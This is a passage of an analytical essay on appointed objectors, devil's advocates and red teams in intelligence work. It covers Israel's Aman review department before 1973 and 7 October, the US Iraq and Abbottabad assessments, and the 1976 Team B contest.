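Sincere dissent also helps identify which judgments are more likely to be wrong. Suppose a group is right in 60 of every 100 judgments, and a sincere dissenter objects to 10 per cent of the right judgments and 70 per cent of the wrong ones. Of the dissenter's 34 objections, 28 are to wrong judgments. An appointed objector objects to all 100 judgments, of which 40 are wrong.

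| What the group hears | Right judgments | Wrong judgments | Chance that the group is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sincere dissenter objects | 6 | 28 | 18% |
| The sincere dissenter stays silent | 54 | 12 | 82% |
| The appointed objector objects | 60 | 40 | 60% |

When a sincere dissenter objects, the group is warned that something may be wrong even before it hears the reasons, and when that person stays silent, the group is reassured. An appointed objector is assigned to object, so the group learns nothing from the mere fact that they did.

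The same calculation can be done with odds. Before anyone speaks, the odds that the group is right are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Hearing an objection multiplies these odds by the chance of an objection if the group is right, divided by the chance of one if it is wrong. For the sincere dissenter, that ratio is 10/70, which lowers the odds to about 0.21, or a probability of 18 per cent. For the appointed objector, it is 100/100, so the odds stay at 1.5.

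The dissenter in this example is useful because they object selectively. Someone who sincerely disagrees with 70 per cent of right claims and 70 per cent of wrong ones has a ratio of 70/70, so the group learns nothing from their objections.

An appointed objector can inform the group only through the content of the objection. Suppose the objector finds a serious flaw in 70 per cent of wrong judgments and appears to find one in 10 per cent of right ones. A listener who can tell a serious flaw from a quibble learns exactly as much from this objector as from the sincere dissenter. But the listener's task is harder, because it requires assessing an argument instead of noticing that a colleague disagrees. The judge of an AI debate faces the same task when the debaters' sides are assigned, since the debaters would disagree whatever the truth was.

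A weak objection can also be informative if the objector has tried hard. The CIA team on the Al Kibar case could find no better alternative explanation than a fake reactor, which was some evidence that the reactor was real, whatever the analysts privately believed.

The arithmetic does not explain Nemeth's management experiment. When the group knew that the devil's advocate believed her own case, it knew as much about her opinion as about the sincere dissenter's. People who cared only about that information would have responded to both the same way.

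### When nobody would otherwise object

All of this assumes that sincere dissenters speak up, and many do not. *The Role of the Dissenting Voter on Jury Deliberation Online* cites research on real jurors in which some voted with the majority while privately preferring a different verdict. Suppose the dissenter in the example is afraid to speak half the time, and so objects to 5 per cent of right judgments and 35 per cent of wrong ones. An objection is still as strong a warning as before. But of every 100 judgments, 26 are now wrong and unchallenged, up from 12, and the group is right only 69 per cent of the time when it hears no objection. If the group does not realise that its dissenter is afraid, it will still take silence to mean an 82 per cent chance that it is right.

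Sometimes nobody objects because nobody disagrees, rather than because dissenters are afraid. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues advise organisations to put people with different opinions on the same committee, but acknowledge that this requires knowing the candidates' opinions in advance and being free to choose the members. A standing board that makes many different decisions cannot change its membership for each one. A group can appoint an objector without meeting either condition. If 40 of its 100 judgments are wrong, it hears a case against all 40, but also against the 60 that are right.

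The role can also protect someone who discloses an awkward fact. Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams* explains that hidden profiles should come to light more often if a devil's advocate is ordered to disclose what she knows, even when it contradicts the apparent consensus. The same extract calls the experimental support mixed and says that an assigned advocate helps a group far less than authentic dissent does.

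An appointed objector might also make it easier for someone who sincerely disagrees to speak. In classic conformity experiments, people were much less likely to go along with a mistaken majority if one other member disagreed with it. Those experiments do not show whether a dissenter would have the same effect if everyone knew the dissenter had been told to disagree.

Even Nemeth sees some value in arguing an assigned position. In *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Schlitz asked Nemeth about the investment firm Finchwood Capital. After the firm decides to buy a stock, its staff spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong, and must then answer questions about it. Nemeth called this "about as close as you could get" to having an actual dissenter. The position is still assigned, but the writers work on it for days, whereas a devil's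 advocate in a meeting may talk for ten minutes. Nemeth gave no figures on whether the memos have improved the firm's investments.

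## Official devil's advocates and red teams in Israel and the United States

Aman, Israel's military intelligence directorate, set up a permanent office to argue against prevailing assessments after it failed to foresee the war of October 1973. In September 2023 the head of that office disputed the accepted view that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza, and on 7 October Hamas killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel. American agencies have more often assigned people to object on a single question, as they did when assessing the Al Kibar site in Syria, or assigned no one.

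### The surprise of 1973

Aman's analysts could see Egypt and Syria preparing for war in 1973, but they relied on a theory that Israelis later called the *conceptzia*. According to this theory, Egypt would not attack until it had enough air power to support a major ground offensive, and Syria would not attack without Egypt. The Agranat Commission, the official inquiry led by the president of Israel's Supreme Court, concluded that Aman had ample warning but ignored it until the morning of the attack because it contradicted the theory, according to *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024). The theory was also wrong about what Egyptian president Anwar Sadat wanted. He needed only to trap Israel in a costly war and make it negotiate over the Sinai, which he could do without defeating the Israeli army.

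Aman had sincere dissenters. On the day before the war, five of its six senior analysts on Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely, but the politicians and generals who read Aman's assessments did not know this. So Israel needed a way to tell its leaders about analysts' existing doubts, as well as someone to raise new ones.

Hanauer and Connell credit the commission with recommending the devil's advocate. Kuperwasser (2007) describes other remedies in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*. The commission wanted the prime minister to have an intelligence adviser, but the agencies resisted and successive prime ministers did not want anyone between them and the agencies. The army also told its regional commands to produce analyses that would compete with Aman's. The Mossad (the foreign intelligence service), the domestic security service and the foreign ministry set up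 analysis departments, but only Aman could assemble a complete picture.

### How the review department works

The office's Hebrew name means roughly "review department". Israelis also call it *Ipcha Mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase for the view that the opposite is true. According to Kuperwasser, its staff are experienced officers whom the analysts respect. They criticise the assessments of Aman's research division and write papers arguing against them. They also write about sudden changes for the worse that the defence establishment thinks unlikely. Their memos go directly to the director of military intelligence and all the major decision-makers, so the analysts they criticise cannot block the memos.

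Any other analyst may write a "different opinion" memo disputing their own department's conclusions. Kuperwasser says that senior officers do not criticise analysts for writing these memos, but that few are written, perhaps because the official assessment already includes the analysts' views. A more worrying possibility is that analysts expect dissent to harm their careers. Kuperwasser ran the research division until 2006, so his favourable account describes an office that was supposed to challenge his own organisation.

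*Review Through Four Stories*, written in Hebrew by three officers who took part in the department's work (Even, Kashi and Israel), explains that the department occasionally issues a formal paper arguing a contrary position. The writer need not believe the argument. If Aman's leaders find the contrary position reasonable, they are supposed to re-examine their own.

In March 1998 Shmuel Even wrote such a paper about southern Lebanon, where Israeli troops were fighting the militia Hezbollah. Aman expected that if Israel withdrew without an agreement with Syria, Hezbollah would carry out more attacks inside Israel. He predicted far fewer, at least for the next few years, because Hezbollah and its backers would not want to risk bringing the Israelis back. He believed his argument. Aman's leaders discussed the paper several times but kept their assessment.

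Two years later the research division produced its own contrary paper, predicting that Hezbollah would not turn to terrorism after a withdrawal. After reading it, the director of military intelligence asked its author, Captain Liat Levy, what she really thought, which an assigned paper cannot show. She replied that she expected a little terrorism, but not "peace and quiet".

Israel withdrew in May 2000, and Hezbollah's attacks along the border declined in the following years, although it kidnapped Israeli soldiers that October. A former head of the research division has called this the department's greatest and only success. The department never persuaded Aman, but Even and colleagues say it found a more receptive audience in the office of the prime minister, Ehud Barak. Its papers gave Barak arguments for withdrawal, but he had already told the army on taking office that he was determined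 to leave Lebanon by July 2000.

Shlomo Kashi, the department's next head, had less success with a warning about missiles. In April 2003 he was teaching a class of naval intelligence officers, who thought that Hezbollah had no good weapon against Israeli ships. Kashi pointed out that Iran made shore-to-ship missiles and gave Hezbollah whatever it asked for. He then searched the files and found several reports that Hezbollah already had such missiles, some of which suggested they were C-802s. He wrote to naval intelligence and got no answer. On 14 July 2006, two days into a war with Hezbollah, a missile hit the Israeli warship *Hanit* and killed four of its crew.

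Naval intelligence had drafted a reply in July 2003 but never sent it. Its analysts wrote that they knew about the reports, but that it made no sense for Iran to give such an advanced missile to a terrorist group. If Kashi had received the draft, he would have seen that the disagreement was about Iran's willingness to supply the missile, not about missing evidence, and he could have challenged the analysts' assumption. He did not press naval intelligence again, though he checked every month for new information. The army's investigators later blamed a lack of intelligence at first. After Kashi brought up his letter at a meeting, the chief of staff had the intelligence part of the inquiry redone.

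### The warnings of September 2023

By 2023 the department had shrunk. *Intelligence Supervision*, a review of a book on the department, published by the Israeli research institute INSS, reports that a recent head of Aman had turned the department into a civilian body. Hanauer and Connell write that it had a staff of one civilian and a few reservists. A group that small could not have examined Aman's assessments of every threat Israel faced.

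The head of the department nevertheless challenged the assessment of Hamas four times in a week. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* describes a letter he wrote on 3 December 2023, obtained by Israel's Channel 12. In it, he said he had sent notes to decision-makers in the army and the government on 21 and 26 September. He said he had also argued against the assessment in a speech at Aman's annual strategic assessment meeting on 26 September, and the next day at a weekly debate before the head of military intelligence.

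He argued that Hamas would "soon" start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and Hamas's rival, the Palestinian Authority, was showing signs of recovery. This directly challenged the belief that Hamas wanted quiet. But the published extracts do not include a date or describe the form the confrontation would take. The headline of Channel 12's own report, which Hanauer and Connell cite, quotes him as having imagined "terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts", which would be much smaller than an invasion by thousands of people. Even a commander who fully accepted the warning would not have known where or when to send troops.

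Others in the army had described how Hamas might attack. Israel had obtained a Hamas plan for a large cross-border assault, code-named Jericho Wall, but officers had dismissed it as aspirational. On 19 September, two days before the review department's first note, the army's Gaza Division circulated a memo warning of a massive attack in which Hamas would take at least 200 hostages, according to Israeli press reports summarised in JNS's *IDF knew weeks before Oct. 7 of Hamas plan*. A paper that combined a reason for Hamas to attack soon with a detailed plan for doing so would have been much more alarming than either alone.

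Leaders also heard the opposite view. Israel National News, citing Channel 12, reported that the Mossad wrote two weeks before the attack that Hamas's leaders in Gaza did not seek a military confrontation. The Mossad responded by citing the government's division of responsibilities among the agencies.

Hanauer and Connell conclude that the department's warnings went unheeded, and doubt that a bigger staff would have made a difference, because senior officers were unwilling to be persuaded. The first request from a senior officer for a sceptical look at Gaza that Hanauer and Connell could identify came on the morning of the attack. After being woken at 3.30 a.m., Herzi Halevi, the army's chief of staff, ordered Aman to reconsider its information without assuming that Hamas was uninterested in war. Hamas attacked about three hours later.

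### What the inquiries have established

The army published the results of its own inquiry in February 2025. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that intelligence officers received at least five signs that night, including the activation of dozens of Israeli SIM cards in Gaza and suspicious movements of rockets. They explained each one as innocent, mainly because similar things had happened before. Nobody assessed all the signs together in a structured way. The Center for Israel Education (2025) lists a lack of critical internal review of estimates among the inquiry's findings.

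A panel of experts then examined the army's investigations. In November 2025 it concluded that the army had "high-quality and exceptional intelligence" before the attack but failed to interpret it or issue a warning, i24NEWS reports. It also judged that the army needed to redo five of the investigations, according to Bob in *New IDF probe reveals failures in five Oct. 7 investigations*. There was still no independent state inquiry, and Ynetnews' *Between accountability and absurdity* blamed the government for stalling one.

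So the army itself has found that it had the evidence and misread it. The account of the four warnings is less certain, because it rests on a letter that the man who gave them wrote after the disaster. He probably didn't invent them, since he named dates and recipients that Aman could easily check, but his summary may be clearer than the original notes. The Gaza Division's memo and the Mossad's paper are also known from press reports.

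Researchers disagree about how much of the blame belongs to intelligence officers. In *Between Two Failures*, a Hebrew comparison of 1973 and 2023, Bar-Joseph finds that Aman's mechanisms for review and doubt failed both times, and that political leaders did not challenge its assessments either. Stein's *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) gives the leaders a larger role, arguing that their worldviews and priorities determine whether they challenge an assessment. If Stein is right, political leaders may ignore even an improved devil's advocate.

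### What one correct warning can show

The September warnings alone do not establish that Israel should have listened to the department. As the earlier calculation showed, a warning is weak evidence unless one knows how often the same person warns when nothing is wrong, and no such figure is public for this department. The four warnings also count as only one success, because they repeated a single judgment.

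Even and colleagues reject this kind of scoring. They argue that if the department's assessments were reliably more accurate than the research division's, Aman should replace the division with the department. In their view, the department's job is to draw attention to exceptions and make senior officers think more carefully, and because it costs almost nothing, being right a few times is enough to justify it. INSS reports that the book takes the same view, that success lies in the competition between interpretations.

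The argument about cost leaves out the resources needed to act on a warning. If the department had sent a similar note about Gaza twice a year for ten years, and the army had reinforced the border for a fortnight each time, the army would have spent 40 weeks on alert to be ready for one attack. Given what happened on 7 October, that might have been well worth doing. It would be much harder to justify if every warning required Israel to call up its reserves, or if the department also sent notes about Lebanon, Syria and Iran. The better defence of the department is therefore that leaders can respond to some warnings with few resources, even if most warnings are wrong.

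Aman could use its files to check how well its contrary papers have predicted events. It could list every such paper since the 1970s, record what each predicted and by when, and count the surprises that the department missed as well as the ones it foresaw. Some cases would be hard to score, because a correct warning looks like a false alarm if the army heeds it and the enemy calls off its attack. But even a rough count would be much more informative than two or three famous successes, which people remember because of what happened next.

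### The United States before and after the Iraq war

The 1973 war also led American officials to consider a devil's advocate. William Colby, the CIA's director, wanted an "automatic challenge" to the consensus, and his staff spent most of 1974 asking intelligence managers how it might work. Marchio recounts that one manager asked what policymakers could do with an objection except worry about it. The staff noticed that managers most readily accepted the versions least likely to have any real effect. Some of the sceptics did think a challenge was worthwhile where a mistake would have very serious consequences for the United States. Colby's initiative produced neither an office nor a fixed procedure.

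In the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, US intelligence agencies jointly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. In its 2004 report on the prewar assessments, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence blamed the error on a shared presumption that led analysts to treat ambiguous evidence as proof. The committee found that this presumption was so strong that nobody used the agencies' existing methods for challenging it, including red teams and devil's advocacy.

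The estimate included a sincere dissent from the State Department's intelligence bureau, which did not accept that the evidence showed a revived nuclear programme. No agency made a similar objection to the main judgments on chemical and biological weapons, so an appointed objector would have been most useful there.

The committee also described a CIA paper of June 2002 on Iraq's possible links to al-Qaeda, which shows how an assigned position can make matters worse. The paper's approach was, according to its introduction, "purposefully aggressive in seeking to draw connections". Stretching the evidence this way can be sensible when everyone has dismissed a danger. In 2002, however, many senior officials already suspected a link, so the paper pushed its readers further toward that view.

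Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in December 2004 in response to the intelligence failures over Iraq and the attacks of September 2001. Section 1017 gave the new Director of National Intelligence 180 days to set up a process and make a person or office responsible for ensuring that agencies conduct "alternative analysis", which the act says is commonly called red-team analysis. The director also had to report to the congressional intelligence committees on its progress. But the section required agencies to do the analysis only "as appropriate" and did not require anyone to respond to a red team's analysis.

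The WMD Commission, a presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, reported in March 2005. It criticized analysts for never seriously considering that Saddam Hussein might have given up his weapons, though it did not think they should necessarily have reached that conclusion. The commission supported the red teams that Congress had just required and wanted them to go further, as groups "licensed to be troublesome" that would argue contrary positions. It added that these positions should not simply be more hawkish, which it considered the flaw in the 1976 Team B exercise.

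### The red team on Abbottabad

In the spring of 2011, the CIA believed it might have found Osama bin Laden. It had followed a courier to a high-walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where a man walked in the garden but never left the compound. Nobody had a clear picture of his face. According to the journalist Mark Bowden's *The Finish* (2012), the leader of the CIA team put the chance that it was bin Laden at 95 per cent. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, put it at 60. Most others gave estimates around 80, and a few went as low as 30 or 40.

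Morell told President Obama that these people were all looking at the same information. Those who had spent recent years breaking up al-Qaeda plots trusted their judgment, while those who had been through the Iraq failure were more cautious. Morell thought the circumstantial case for Iraqi weapons had been stronger than the case for bin Laden's presence.

Michael Leiter, who ran the National Counterterrorism Center and had worked for the WMD Commission, urged the White House to have a red team examine the evidence before the president acted. The team had only a few days, and Leiter presented its results at a meeting on 28 April. Its lowest estimate of the chance that bin Laden was in the compound was about 40 per cent and none was close to 95, so the range of opinion was as wide as before. Obama called the decision "a flip of the coin" at the meeting. He ordered the raid the next day, and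 bin Laden was there. That does not prove the red team wrong, since something with a 40 per cent chance happens two times in five.

Obama later complained that the probabilities had disguised uncertainty instead of giving him useful information. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser examine this reaction in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*. They argue that a decision-maker can always reduce a range of probabilities to a single figure without losing anything that matters to an immediate choice. The simplest way is to average them. Estimates of 95, 80, 60 and 40 per cent average about 69 per cent, well above the 50 per cent of a coin toss.

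The difference between 50 and 69 per cent could have changed the decision. Suppose the president valued finding bin Laden at 10 points and counted a raid on the wrong house as a loss of 15. At 50 per cent, the expected value of a raid is 5 minus 7.5, or −2.5 points, so he should not order it. At 69 per cent, it is 6.9 minus 4.65, or 2.25 points, so he should. Obama went ahead despite thinking that the odds were even, so rounding down did not prevent the raid.

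A simple average may still not be the right figure. The red team was told to look for weaknesses, which may partly explain its lower estimates. The president could reasonably have given them less weight than an equally low estimate from someone like Morell, who was free to reach any conclusion.

Friedman and Zeckhauser think "confidence" should instead describe how far an estimate might move if new information arrived. This matters when the decision-maker can wait. If another month of surveillance could have raised the estimate from 69 per cent to 95 or lowered it to 20, Obama would have had to weigh the value of that information against the risk of a leak. A red team could help by saying which new evidence would change its mind.

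### Who had to respond

| Case | Independence | Access to evidence | Did anyone have to answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli review department | Separate from the research division, but under the same intelligence chief | Kashi could search the files in 2003; what his successor saw in 2023 is not public | No |
| Iraq estimate, 2002 | No appointed objector | The evidence was available, but nobody had the task | There was no appointed objection to answer |
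| Abbottabad red team, 2011 | Led from outside the CIA | The evidence that the CIA had | No rule required it, but the president heard the result before deciding |

The Israeli warnings failed even though the head of the department disagreed openly with the whole intelligence establishment and could write to anyone he liked. Independence can also be a handicap. INSS notes that the department's staff strain relations with the analysts by criticizing them, and do not always know what the analysts have already said and done. According to the book INSS reviews, the department is most effective when the head of Aman trusts the person running it. Depending on that trust leaves the department head less free to object than the right to send memos suggests.

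The objections that leaders considered were about decisions they already had to make. Obama had to choose whether to order a raid, Bush's advisers had to respond to Israel's evidence about Al Kibar, and Barak had to decide how to leave Lebanon. In September 2023, Israel's leaders faced no comparable decision about Gaza. They could read a note saying that Hamas would soon attack, disagree with it and carry on without telling anyone why. If the research division had been obliged to reply in writing within a few days, its analysts would have had to explain why they still thought Hamas wanted quiet, and might have looked again at the Jericho Wall plan to do so.

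## The 1976 contest between Team B and the official analysts

In 1976, the CIA gave three panels of outsiders, known together as Team B, the secret evidence behind the US government's main estimate of Soviet nuclear forces and asked whether it would support different conclusions. The officials writing that year's estimate, who became Team A, then had to meet the panels and argue over their drafts face to face. Enough information has since become public to check many of the claims.

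### Why the advisers wanted a contest

In the 1960s, the National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs) on Soviet nuclear forces forecast far fewer intercontinental missiles than the Soviet Union went on to build. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* compares the forecasts with the later counts of missile launchers.

| Year of the estimate | Forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
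| 1963 | 400–700 by 1969 | 858 |
| 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| 1965 | 500–800 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

Even Air Force intelligence, which usually gave the highest figures, expected only 600 to 900 missiles when it dissented from the 1964 estimate. The estimators had assumed that Soviet leaders would stop building missiles once they had enough to deter an attack. Garthoff, who was a State Department official at the time, finds this assumption hard to understand, because the United States also wanted deterrence and had chosen to build more than 1,000. In December 1957 the agencies had made the opposite mistake, forecasting up to 500 Soviet missiles by mid-1961, when the actual number was four.

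Officials had suggested outside competition before. Pulcini's *Breaking the ONE* describes a 1966 proposal for a "Wise Man's Group" of insiders and outsiders to reconsider Soviet intentions. A White House staff member dismissed it as "another Gaither panel", a reference to a 1957 exercise that had greatly overestimated Soviet nuclear strength. In August 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers who thought the NIEs were still too low, asked President Ford to authorise a "competitive analysis". William Colby, then the CIA's director, persuaded the board to study the estimate in progress first. The board found weaknesses in it and repeated its request in April 1976.

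Colby's successor, George Bush, agreed. The State Department's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis* records that a CIA official sent the board a draft of the letter in which the board would set the ground rules. Bush had authorized this in a handwritten note that read "let her fly!! OK."

### Three panels and one estimate

Team B's three panels examined the accuracy of Soviet missiles, Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft, and Soviet strategic objectives. Richard Pipes, a Harvard professor, led the panel on objectives. Its members and advisers included the retired generals Daniel Graham and John Vogt and the arms-control official Paul Wolfowitz.

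Team A began its estimate before Team B's panels existed and covered many more subjects than they did. The two sides used the same data and wrote separately, with occasional contact. After the panels finished their first drafts, the two sides met for three formal confrontations.

The two teams had different tasks. Team A had to give the agencies' best judgment. Team B's panel on objectives had to determine "whether a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious and threatening than the NIEs said, according to Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976). That standard is easy to meet, since one can often make a good case for something false. The minutes in the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) show that the members agreed at the outset to produce a "lawyer's brief". A week later Pipes told them to see whether the data allowed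 a different estimate of the threat and, if so, to argue for it as strongly as possible. They had twelve weeks, which they called too short in their report.

### What the Senate committee found

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence evaluated the procedure in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). The committee considered an outside challenge legitimate and thought the two technical panels had produced the most useful exchanges, with real give-and-take. The discussions of Soviet objectives were more heated and settled less.

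The CIA minutes suggest a reason for the difference. In September, Roland Herbst of the accuracy panel told the other panels that nobody had data on the guidance systems of two new Soviet missiles, the SS-18 and SS-19, but that his group thought Soviet instruments were better than the NIEs estimated. People who disagree about a guidance system can at least agree on which measurement is missing, but no measurement would have shown whether Soviet leaders hoped to win a nuclear war.

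The committee's main complaint was that the choice of members for the objectives panel "predetermined" the outcome. Team B said openly in its report that the organisers chose people known to take a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. Members of the advisory board, which was a party to the dispute, had helped to choose these advocates for its side, and the board then received the result. The board and the CIA had agreed that the panel would write alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate, but the panel also spent much of its effort attacking old NIEs, whose forecasts were much easier to criticise once the outcomes were known.

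The agencies also made a mistake in sending "relatively junior specialists" to argue against famous and articulate opponents. Listeners may mistake rank or fluency for evidence, and a young analyst with the better argument may hesitate to press it against a general. The committee does not name a point that Team A lost for this reason, but the agencies could easily have reduced the risk by sending senior people or asking both sides for written answers.

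The contest also presented the agencies as doves, although their analysts held a wide range of views. In the NIE of December 1976, Air Force intelligence wrote that the Soviet Union had "made great strides" towards general military superiority. The State Department's analysts doubted that Soviet leaders expected any gain over the next ten years that would substantially change their behaviour. Team B's view therefore already had sincere supporters inside the government. The two-team format hid a disagreement among at least three groups.

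Someone then leaked the results to the press. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence could not find out who had done it, but said the leaked accounts were garbled and one-sided. It rejected a claim in the New York Times that Team B had turned the estimate "around 180 degrees". Members of Team B had discussed publicity on 2 December, when Pipes wanted as large an audience as possible for the report, while Wolfowitz feared that selective leaks would distort it and discredit their work.

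Finally, the committee found that both sides had defined strategic power too narrowly, concentrating on military hardware and writing little about world events outside the arms race. This criticism is only partly fair to Team B, which argued that Soviet leaders saw weapons as one instrument among many, alongside trade, ideology and foreign communist parties. But the ten papers in which Team B presented its evidence were mostly about military programmes.

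The committee recommended that outside critiques continue, with broadly representative panels and closer supervision. It did not try to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union.

### The senators' replies

Three members of the committee added their own views. Gary Hart, a Colorado Democrat, judged the exercise more harshly than the committee had, calling it "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the NIE bleaker. He pointed out that agencies could already dissent from an estimate, and that the Defense Department had more people on Team A than either the CIA or the State Department. He believed that outsiders with known opinions, assigned to advocate one position, had intimidated analysts with more balanced views. Any intimidation was incomplete, since the State Department's analysts still dissented that December in favor of a milder view.

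Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a New York Democrat, defended the one-sided panel. He argued that it was reasonable to choose people who had disagreed with earlier estimates, because the board wanted to know why those estimates had been so misleading. He added that critics would call any panel biased if they disliked its findings. He suggested that a similar exercise in 1962 might have used strategists who had been sceptical of the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in missiles.

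Moynihan's example counts against his argument. By 1962 the agencies had largely corrected the inflated forecasts behind the missile gap, and from 1963 their long-range forecasts were far too low. A panel of sceptics would have pushed them lower still. Choosing advocates to oppose the last mistake works only if the next mistake is in the same direction. Someone at a joint meeting of the Team B panels had noticed this problem and remarked that periods of underestimation follow periods of overestimation, according to CIA minutes that conceal the speaker's name.

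Malcolm Wallop, a Wyoming Republican, objected to the committee's refusal to say who was right. He argued that an estimate's quality depends above all on its accuracy, so it was "logically impossible" to compare the quality of the two arguments without asking which was true. He also thought the committee had expressed its opinions indirectly by portraying Team B as a narrow group with fixed ideas. He wanted more competing teams, each making the best case it could from the evidence.

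Wallop is right that a good exchange can end in a bad estimate, as happened with the accuracy panel. But readers can find some flaws in an argument without knowing the answer. Team B's paper on submarine detection noted that the Soviet Union had spent heavily on finding submarines by means other than sound, yet nobody had seen it deploy a working system. The paper called this absence "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviets might have deployed some systems already. A careful reader in 1976 could have objected that if seeing nothing suggests a hidden system, it is hard to imagine what evidence would count against one.

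### Was the criticism fair?

Much of Team B's criticism of the official estimates was justified. The forecasts of the 1960s had been badly wrong, and they rested on an assumption about Soviet aims that the estimators had not supported. Team B blamed "mirror-imaging", the habit of supposing that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. Garthoff, who is scathing about Team B, finds the same habit in the official estimates. For years American analysts could not see why the Soviet Union built so many medium-range bombers and missiles, because they thought of Europe and Asia as peripheral, while Soviet planners faced hostile forces stationed there, close to their own borders.

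By 1976, however, some of the criticism was out of date. The 1973 estimate had already said that Soviet leaders would seek numerical superiority if they could get it, and Team B conceded that the last two years' estimates were more realistic. Wallop answered that for most of the decade dissenting views had appeared only in "little footnotes".

Team B also misread one of its strongest pieces of evidence. Earlier in 1976 the CIA had doubled its estimate of Soviet defence spending without finding any more weapons. Team B took the larger budgets as further proof that the military had priority in the economy, and concluded that civilian needs were unlikely to limit Soviet nuclear forces in the foreseeable future. The State Department documents quote Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, telling Ford that analysts had "overestimated [Soviet] efficiency" and that the change made no difference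 to Soviet military strength. If the same forces cost twice as much as previously thought, they were a heavier burden on the economy, which was a reason to expect civilian needs to limit them sooner.

### Were Team B's own estimates right?

Mostly they were not. The table compares some of the claims in Team B's report with what Garthoff says happened.

| Subject | Team B's claim in 1976 | What happened |
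|---|---|---|
| Backfire bomber | Perhaps 500 built by early 1984 | 235 |
| SS-16 mobile intercontinental missile | The programme would "continue apace" | The Soviet Union deployed none |
| Submarine detection without sound | Some systems might already be in use, with more to follow in a few years | The threat did not arise |
| Limits from the civilian economy | None so far, and unlikely in the foreseeable future | Leaders had just slowed the growth of military spending, and kept it slow for nine years |

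Team B also put the Soviet Union's civil defence goal at fewer than 10 million casualties in a nuclear war, and saw no reason why the country should not achieve it. By 1980, CIA studies estimated about 40 million immediate casualties, including 15 million deaths, even if the Soviet Union had evacuated its cities and filled its shelters. With little or no preparation, the estimate was 120 million casualties. The CIA figures are also untested estimates.

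Garthoff's conclusion that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the NIE proved wrong is a little too sweeping, because Team B often wrote about what could happen. Garthoff says, for example, that Team B expected the Soviet Union to field a mobile anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defence. The report says only that mobile components, combined with existing anti-aircraft missiles, "could produce a significant ABM capability". Team B also warned that the Soviet Union could quickly turn its medium-range SS-20 missiles into intercontinental ones by adding a third stage. The Soviet Union never did, but that does not prove that it couldn't have. Such wording protects an advocate from being proved wrong, but it gives a president little help in deciding how much to spend on the danger. A probability beside each claim would have been much more useful, and would have let people score the two teams later.

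The claims about intentions are harder to check. Team B wrote that within ten years Soviet leaders "may well expect" to have enough superiority to challenge the West's vital interests by force. Ten years later Mikhail Gorbachev was in power and pressing for radical disarmament. Garthoff accepts that nobody can fully settle what earlier Soviet leaders hoped for, but says there is no evidence that they ever believed they could survive and win a nuclear war.

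Defenders of Team B put more weight on its method and influence. The introduction to the National Institute for Public Policy's *Intelligence Report of Team B* argues that the report exposed mirror-imaging and other faults that still affect American assessments, and that it changed how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat. The introduction does not compare Team B's forecasts with events. The faults it lists were real, but an analyst who sees that colleagues have misread an adversary can still misread that adversary in a different way.

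### A mistake on both sides

Team B and the CIA made similar errors about Soviet spending. In the years after the contest, the CIA estimated that Soviet defence spending was growing by 4 to 5 per cent a year. In 1982 its analysts worked out that the actual rate since 1976 had been about 2 per cent, with almost no growth in weapons purchases. A judge who had sided entirely with the CIA would still have believed in a growth rate at least twice the actual one.

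Neither team had a reason to discover this. Team B was looking for signs that the agencies had understated the threat, and the agencies were defending themselves against that charge, so nobody had the job of arguing that both sides were overstating it. Garthoff writes that the government needed "a more imaginative and far-seeing 'Team C'". That is easy to say in hindsight, but in 1976 the board could have asked another panel to use the same data to make the best case that the Soviet Union was weaker and more cautious.

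### Did later estimates improve?

The agencies went from underestimating Soviet forces to overestimating them. In every year from 1978 to 1985, even the low end of their forecast range for Soviet warheads was above the number the Soviet Union deployed. Every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986 also overestimated how fast it would modernise its nuclear forces. Of 17 new or improved weapons systems, the agencies expected ten too early and only one too late. Much of this comes from a 1989 internal CIA review that Garthoff uses.

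Team B did not start this trend, since the estimates of 1974 and 1975 already overstated the pace of modernisation. Garthoff thinks it had little effect afterwards either. He says it encouraged the Air Force and other military intelligence services and made some CIA statements about Soviet aims more cautious, but he attributes the later changes that resembled Team B's arguments to new evidence. The National Institute for Public Policy credits Team B with far more influence. If that is correct, it is an awkward defence of Team B, because the estimates it influenced were too high.

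Missile accuracy shows why one should judge Team B's criticism, its alternative estimate and the agencies' later estimates separately. Team B's criticism was right, since the agencies had tended to underestimate the accuracy of Soviet missiles in the early 1970s. But Team B then overestimated the accuracy of the SS-18 and SS-19, and the agencies made the same mistake from 1977 to 1980. According to Garthoff, the agencies raised their figures after Soviet missile tests in late 1977 and early 1978 went better than expected, and had not simply given in to Team B.

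By 1978 the agencies expected that a Soviet attack could threaten America's land-based Minuteman missiles by 1980 or 1981, and fear of this "window of vulnerability" became a major political issue. The agencies discovered their error about accuracy in 1983, and a later estimate moved the date of the danger to the early 1990s. The Senate committee had finished its work five years before the discovery, so it did not know that the kind of panel it considered most successful had reached the wrong answer.

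### Advocates chosen for their opinions

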